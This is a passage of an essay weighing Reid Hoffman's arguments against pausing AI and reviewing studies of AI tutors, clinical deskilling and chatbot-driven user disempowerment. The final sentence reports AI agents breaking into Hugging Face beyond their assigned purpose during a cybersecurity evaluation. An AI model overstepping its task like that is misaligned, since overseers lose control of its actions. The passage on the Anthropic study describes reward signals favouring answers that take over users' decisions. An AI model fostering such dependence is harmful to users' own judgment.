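Hoffman also argues that a pause would hand power to the wrong people. Only developers who care about humanity are likely to heed a call to stop, so the call leaves the work to those who don't. In the Center for Humane Technology's *FEED DROP*, a conversation with the organisation's co-founder Aza Raskin, he called pause letters "dumb" for this reason. The objection is strong against open letters, which bind nobody, but much weaker against a law, which binds careless companies along with careful ones, at least within one country. To extend the objection to foreign rivals, Hoffman has to rely on his claim that coordination fails.

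Raskin questioned whether winning the race would help. He said that people who want to beat China imagine they are racing towards a weapon they can control, though nobody has shown that they can. If he is right, a careful winner could still lose control of what it built. Hoffman replied that critics should accept that there will be a race and propose ways to improve the odds within it. The two agreed on one such measure, requiring AI companies to answer set questions about the harm their products do.

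Delay also causes harm. Hoffman told the Council on Foreign Relations that a medical assistant better than today's average family doctor could soon run on every smartphone, and that those who fail to build it quickly are responsible for the suffering in the meantime. This is a serious argument against delaying useful products. But in the conversation with Raskin, he said that such an assistant could reach people within months if liability law allowed it, so a pause in training more powerful models wouldn't delay it.

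Hoffman also argues that small risks taken early prevent large ones. In Perugia, he cited the economist Hyman Minsky, who held that long periods of financial stability breed instability. Hoffman inferred that too many safeguards can make a system brittle, and that pausing to avoid risk is usually more dangerous than accepting it. But Minsky's idea also supports the worry that a long run of harmless AI releases could make companies and regulators overconfident, just as calm markets encourage reckless lending.

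This approach worked only partly for cars, where competition delivered a safety feature that buyers wanted but regulation was necessary for one that the industry opposed. In a review for Asia Times, Urban Lehner, a former Asia correspondent for *The Wall Street Journal*, retells an example from *Superagency*. Hand cranks broke drivers' wrists, arms and jaws until Charles Kettering invented the electric starter in 1911, and Cadillac offered it the next year without any law requiring it. But Hoffman told the Council on Foreign Relations that carmakers resisted seat belts and that the government had to insist.

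### The charge of determinism

Hoffman's case against a pause again invites the charge of technological determinism. Goldman (2025), in *Reid Hoffman’s new book touts humanity’s ‘superagency’ over AI*, asked him whether society could decide how much pain to accept from a new technology. Hoffman replied that in a sense it could, but "I've never seen it happen." He said that people have a right to offer new products and others to adopt them, though he allowed that cigarettes and opioids are harder cases.

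Hoffman still replies that people can shape, for better or worse, what they can't prevent. At the LSE he compared technology to marble, which a sculptor can carve only by respecting its properties. However, shaping AI often needs the same coordination as pausing it. An expensive safeguard puts a careful company behind a careless one, much as a pause would. The electric starter avoided this problem because it helped sell cars, and seat belts did because a government could require them of every manufacturer in its market. Hoffman can therefore expect shaping AI to work where safety is profitable or where a state can enforce it. When a safeguard is expensive and foreign rivals refuse to adopt it, his reasons for expecting a pause to fail also apply to shaping AI.

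### How serious is the risk?

Lehner enjoyed *Superagency* but thought it didn't answer the main question of how serious the risk is of a "Terminator scenario", in which machines turn on people. He doubted that innovation alone could contain that risk if it isn't negligible. He suspected that Hoffman had a convincing answer and wished he had shared it.

Hoffman told Raskin in an interview that the danger from AI was "above zero". On The Last Invention, he called Hinton's estimate of a 60% chance of extinction "completely incorrect" and argued that people should consider existential risks together, as a portfolio. He expects AI to lower the total risk because, although it adds a danger of its own, it could reduce the danger from pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and climate change.

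The portfolio argument is sensible, but it depends on the number Lehner asked for. Suppose, for illustration, that the other dangers carry a 5% chance of extinction this century and that AI would halve it. AI then lowers the total risk only if its own chance of causing extinction is below about 2.6%. Even if AI removed every other danger, its own risk would have to stay below 5%. Hoffman therefore has to show that AI's risk is small, which he can't do just by rejecting Hinton's 60% figure.

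The portfolio argument also doesn't count against a short pause. If the other dangers carry a 5% risk per century, delaying AI's help by a year adds at most about 0.05 percentage points of risk. The delay would be worthwhile if a year of safety work reduced AI's own risk by more than that. To oppose such a pause, Hoffman has to rely on his claims that rivals would ignore it or that it would achieve little.

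### Hoffman's position in 2026

In 2026, people inside the AI industry called for a slowdown. In July, workers at leading AI companies asked for one, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other AI leaders said they supported pacing the technology's advance, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. In September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published a plan to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees and have companies coordinate with the help of democratic governments (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). The plan would also seek coordination with authoritarian governments, although Amodei acknowledged that China's cooperation would be hard to get.

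In *AI for All Americans*, Hoffman (2026) responded on September 16 that "there is genuine existential risk". He applauded Amodei's proposal as a serious attempt to reconcile safety with technological leadership. But he rejected an "absolute moratorium", which he said would depend on unrealistic global cooperation and shift power to "less accountable hands", such as hostile nations.

This is a change from 2023, when he wanted AI to move faster. It also makes the bloomer's willingness to slow down somewhat more concrete, since he now supports a slower pace for the most powerful models. But it weakens his coordination argument against a pause. Companies can't keep to an agreed pace unless rivals cooperate, and less than a year earlier he had called a general agreement to slow down a pipe dream. He now needs to explain why people can coordinate to slow down but not to stop.

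He could answer that slower development lets the leaders keep their lead, while a complete stop lets anyone who cheats overtake them. A ban might also need more intrusive enforcement. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that when the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause in November, the entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". These are differences of degree, because a speed limit also tempts companies to cheat and requires checks on compliance.

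Hoffman's use of history changed less. In *AI for All Americans* he writes that societies which harnessed industrial technology became global powers, while the others had to live with decisions made elsewhere. The weavers lived in a society that harnessed it, but national success didn't protect their wages. Hoffman now gives this problem more weight. He says that many Americans are still waiting for the prosperity they were promised from technology, and that extreme accelerationists offer little to a worker who loses a job in 2027. He also thinks that communities should decide whether to accept data centres and on what terms. This is a more modest version of the collective choice he told Goldman he had never seen.

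On December 7, 2026, Hoffman forecast a "cyber hurricane" for the coming year. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Reid Hoffman predicts a 'cyber hurricane' next year*, reports that he put the chance of having to rewrite the internet at "above 0%", because AI's mathematical ability might threaten the encryption the internet relies on. He still argued against slowing down, saying that it doesn't help people predict the future.

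Besides better prediction, another possible reason to slow down is to gain time to prepare. Hoffman said that encryption built into chips is slower and harder to fix, so a delay in stronger attack tools would let manufacturers replace more of it. But developers can't recall models that attackers have already downloaded, so a pause would leave those in use. Hoffman cited an attack in October, when hackers heated supermarket refrigerators across France. He thought they were probably Iranian and had used downloadable models without safety limits; France blamed a unit tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Iran denied it. Stopping work at the leading companies could also leave defenders with weaker tools. Hoffman wants the most intensive computing and effort to go into defence. That would probably take an agreement or a rule, since companies competing for customers have little reason to reserve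 computing power for defence voluntarily.

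## What studies of AI in use show about human agency

In step 5 of his argument, Hoffman predicts that AI will extend human agency if people steer it well. Enough people now use AI for researchers to check parts of this prediction. In a passage quoted in KQED's *In “SuperAgency,” Reid Hoffman Argues AI Will Empower, not Diminish, Us*, Hoffman and Beato compare AI to the car, which gave people new physical mobility, and write that AI gives them "new superpowers of cognitive mobility". Hoffman thinks these powers are worth some loss of skill. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson objected in 2025 that people come to rely on AI too heavily and supervise it inattentively. In People Matters' *Is AI expanding human agency or outsourcing it?*, the reviewer suspects that users mostly hand decisions to algorithms to get their work done, rather than gaining agency.

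This dispute conflates three things that researchers can measure separately: how well people perform with AI, what they can do without it, and how much control they have over their own decisions. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to write to the landlord about a broken boiler. The letter may be better than anything the tenant could have written. The tenant may be better or worse at writing the next one alone. And the demands in the letter may or may not be the ones the tenant wanted to make. Hoffman's "superpowers" are about performance, but he defines agency in terms of making choices and influencing one's own life, which is closer to control.

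Most experiments so far have measured performance or skill. None of them tests step 1, because whether toolmaking defines the human species doesn't change what an exam result shows about AI.

### Scores with AI and scores without it

The clearest evidence that AI can raise performance without improving skill comes from an experiment in high school mathematics. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave some students access to GPT-4 while they practised. One version, GPT Base, worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, while the other, GPT Tutor, had safeguards meant to make students do the reasoning. Practice scores rose by 48% with GPT Base and by 127% with GPT Tutor. In a later exam without AI, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than students who had never had access. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented this harm,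 but students who had used it did no better in the exam than those who had practised without AI, despite their much larger gains in practice.

Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that people who use AI as a crutch may never build the skills they need to use it effectively. If so, Hoffman's "fair price" is fair only for some skills. Forgetting long division matters little when a calculator is available, but people can't check an AI system's work if they can't tell a sound proof from a bad one.

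*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a smaller experiment in a course on mathematical proofs, where 75 randomly chosen students got access to AI support earlier than 78 others. The early group scored 2.56 points higher on homework. On a midterm without AI, it scored an estimated 2.47 points lower, with a margin of error from 5.60 points lower to 0.66 higher. The midterm result is too uncertain to show harm, but the homework gain didn't carry over.

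In other experiments, AI helped students learn. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, randomly assigned 334 university students to prepare for an exam with or without an AI tutor. The tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class past roughly a tenth of their classmates. Students with unrestricted access did better than those who first had to read on their own, which is evidence against the idea that AI helps learning only when someone restricts it.

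*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) combined 14 earlier studies and found a mean gain of 0.19 standard deviations. In the paper's own experiment, AI raised test scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but the gain faded, and students with AI didn't think they knew more. They were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, so some of the early gain may not have been learning.

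### AI tutors in ordinary classes

In one of the most encouraging school trials, teachers did much of the steering that step 5 calls for. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. Researchers randomly chose half the classrooms in each school and grade to use Gemini, the company's AI model, in two lessons a week for eight weeks. Teachers set the goals, wrote the opening prompts and led a class discussion after pupils had worked with Gemini in pairs.

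These classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate. An outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. Teachers in both groups had the same training, so training alone can't explain the gain. But the trial compared ordinary lessons with a package that included Gemini, devices, pair work and discussions, so it can't isolate Gemini's effect.

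Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained most. Google estimates that a pupil one standard deviation above average would have gained about 0.45, and one standard deviation below average only about 0.06. Hoffman's compass favours technology that increases agency broadly, so this uneven gain matters even though the average result was good. Google acknowledges the problem and says that better AI alone won't solve it.

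Most students in a Tennessee study made little use of the AI tutor they were given. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied struggling students in 18 middle schools for two years. They randomly chose grades within each school to practise on the learning site Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints but withholds answers. Mathematics scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the gain expected from Khan Academy without AI, based on other research. Almost every student tried Khanmigo at least once, but the typical student wrote to it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were very short answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen student could already use the technology as a good tutor, but that most students don't.

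This is a problem for Hoffman's hope that "hands-on access" will spread the benefits of AI. These students had free access, time set aside in the school day and a teacher in the room, and most still didn't ask for help. The trial doesn't show that the tutor is ineffective for students who do use it, since so few used it much.

Design may change that. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of 6,000 Arizona middle schoolers who had access to Goblins, an AI tutor that talks aloud through a cartoon version of their own teacher. Half used it for at least two problems a week. These regular users scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less or not at all, although the regular users may have been more motivated. Jing Liu of the University of Maryland, who led the study, suspects that students liked being able to talk to the tutor.

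Liu also led the trial whose result counts most against Hoffman's argument. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned half of 30 university instructors to add an AI study assistant to their courses, which had 2,379 students in all. Among sections of the same course, those with the assistant had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower and participation in online course activities 0.90 standard deviations lower. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their families to attend university.

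The education professor Brendan Bartanen doubts these results. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026), he points out that only about 15% of students with access ever used the assistant, and many of those used it once. If the whole effect came through them, they would have lost an average of about 2.5 standard deviations each (0.37 ÷ 0.15), which isn't credible for a tool they rarely used. The assistant may have changed how instructors taught, or the two groups of instructors may have differed by chance, which is a real risk with only 30 of them. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students instead of answering directly. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI tutoring harms learning, but it also doesn't support the idea that adding a chatbot to a course improves grades.

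Students learned more with AI that instructors had designed for their own classes, according to *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026). Their scores were 0.32 standard deviations higher than those in control classes, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.59. Researchers measured learning mostly with supervised paper exams, where students couldn't use AI.

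This supports the condition in step 5, since AI seems to teach best when someone builds a lesson around it. But in Sierra Leone and at the 19 universities, teachers built the lessons and the students didn't choose how to use AI. The students gained skill, but their scores can't show whether people left to themselves would use AI to gain more control over their lives.

### Doctors after routine use of AI

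AI might cause experienced workers to lose skills, as well as keep students from gaining them. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of this risk in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, covering 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, the researchers compared 795 colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 performed without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

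A drop of six percentage points would matter to patients. But the researchers had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so a change in patients or in the season could explain some of the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also said in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors might have influenced the findings. The researchers told The Hospitalist that detection fell more in centres that started with higher rates. Perhaps the best doctors had more skill to lose, but unusually high rates also tend to fall back toward the average by chance.

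Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in a newer Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the doctors used AI, and counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
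|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, those doctors were not clearly better or worse afterwards than before. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed, and the margin of error rules out a fall as steep as the Polish estimate, but not a smaller one. The Norwegian design is stronger in one respect, because each doctor worked without AI again after a period of using it. But the study included only 13 doctors, and three of the inexperienced ones performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

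However, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better than those who trained conventionally, though the study included only six doctors. Together, these studies make skill loss a reasonable concern but not an established effect.

They also complicate Hoffman's idea of a fair price, because AI gave the experienced Norwegian doctors no measurable improvement to make up for any skill they lost to it. Inexperienced doctors did improve with AI, and a hospital that always had it running might accept some decline in their unaided work. Even then, someone has to notice the growths that the AI misses. Olson's worry about inattentive supervision applies here, but the researchers counted what doctors found and didn't test how well they caught the AI's mistakes.

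### Control over one's own decisions

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue that a person can lose a skill without losing control, as when someone forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values. That helps Hoffman's argument, since many of the skills people give up to machines are not needed for these purposes.

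Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, studied 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. They used automated, privacy-preserving tools to find conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgments with the AI's or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of the most common problem, false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. The problems were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones.

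In one pattern, users asked Claude what to say to romantic partners, then appeared to send its messages almost word for word. Claude supplied the wording and emojis, and told users how many hours to wait before replying. Some users later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, and one phrase they used was "it wasn't me". Like the tenant's letter, such a message may be better written than the user's own and still fail to express what the user wanted.

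The low rate favours Hoffman's argument, but it doesn't show that AI extends agency. The conversations usually didn't reveal what people did next, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They didn't compare users with people who lacked AI, some of whom would have deferred to a friend or a horoscope instead. They also didn't count the conversations that gave people more control, such as those that helped a patient understand a diagnosis. Because they analysed each conversation separately, they could easily miss a dependence that grew over months. Even a low rate can mean many cases. If a service handled 100 million conversations a day and one in 2,000 was severe, there would be 50,000 severe cases every day.

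Sharma and colleagues' findings on user approval are more troubling for Hoffman. Among conversations that users chose to rate, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the mix of people giving ratings may have changed. But users gave the moderate or severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average. That is a problem for iterative deployment, because companies that treat approval as a sign of success could adjust their systems to take over more of users' decisions. Sharma and colleagues found a hint of this in the kind of model that companies use to predict which answers people prefer when training chatbots. Even after being trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher.

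People may also approve because they want to defer, and adults are entitled to take advice. A company could test agency better by asking users weeks later whether they still stand by what they did than by measuring their immediate satisfaction. The answers would also provide a measure for Hoffman's compass.

These results don't settle the argument about gradual disempowerment, which is about whether institutions will still need people. The studies also provide little evidence about AI agents that act largely on their own, because they cover only tutors, detection aids and chatbots, which all work alongside a person. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went beyond the purpose people had assigned them when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.
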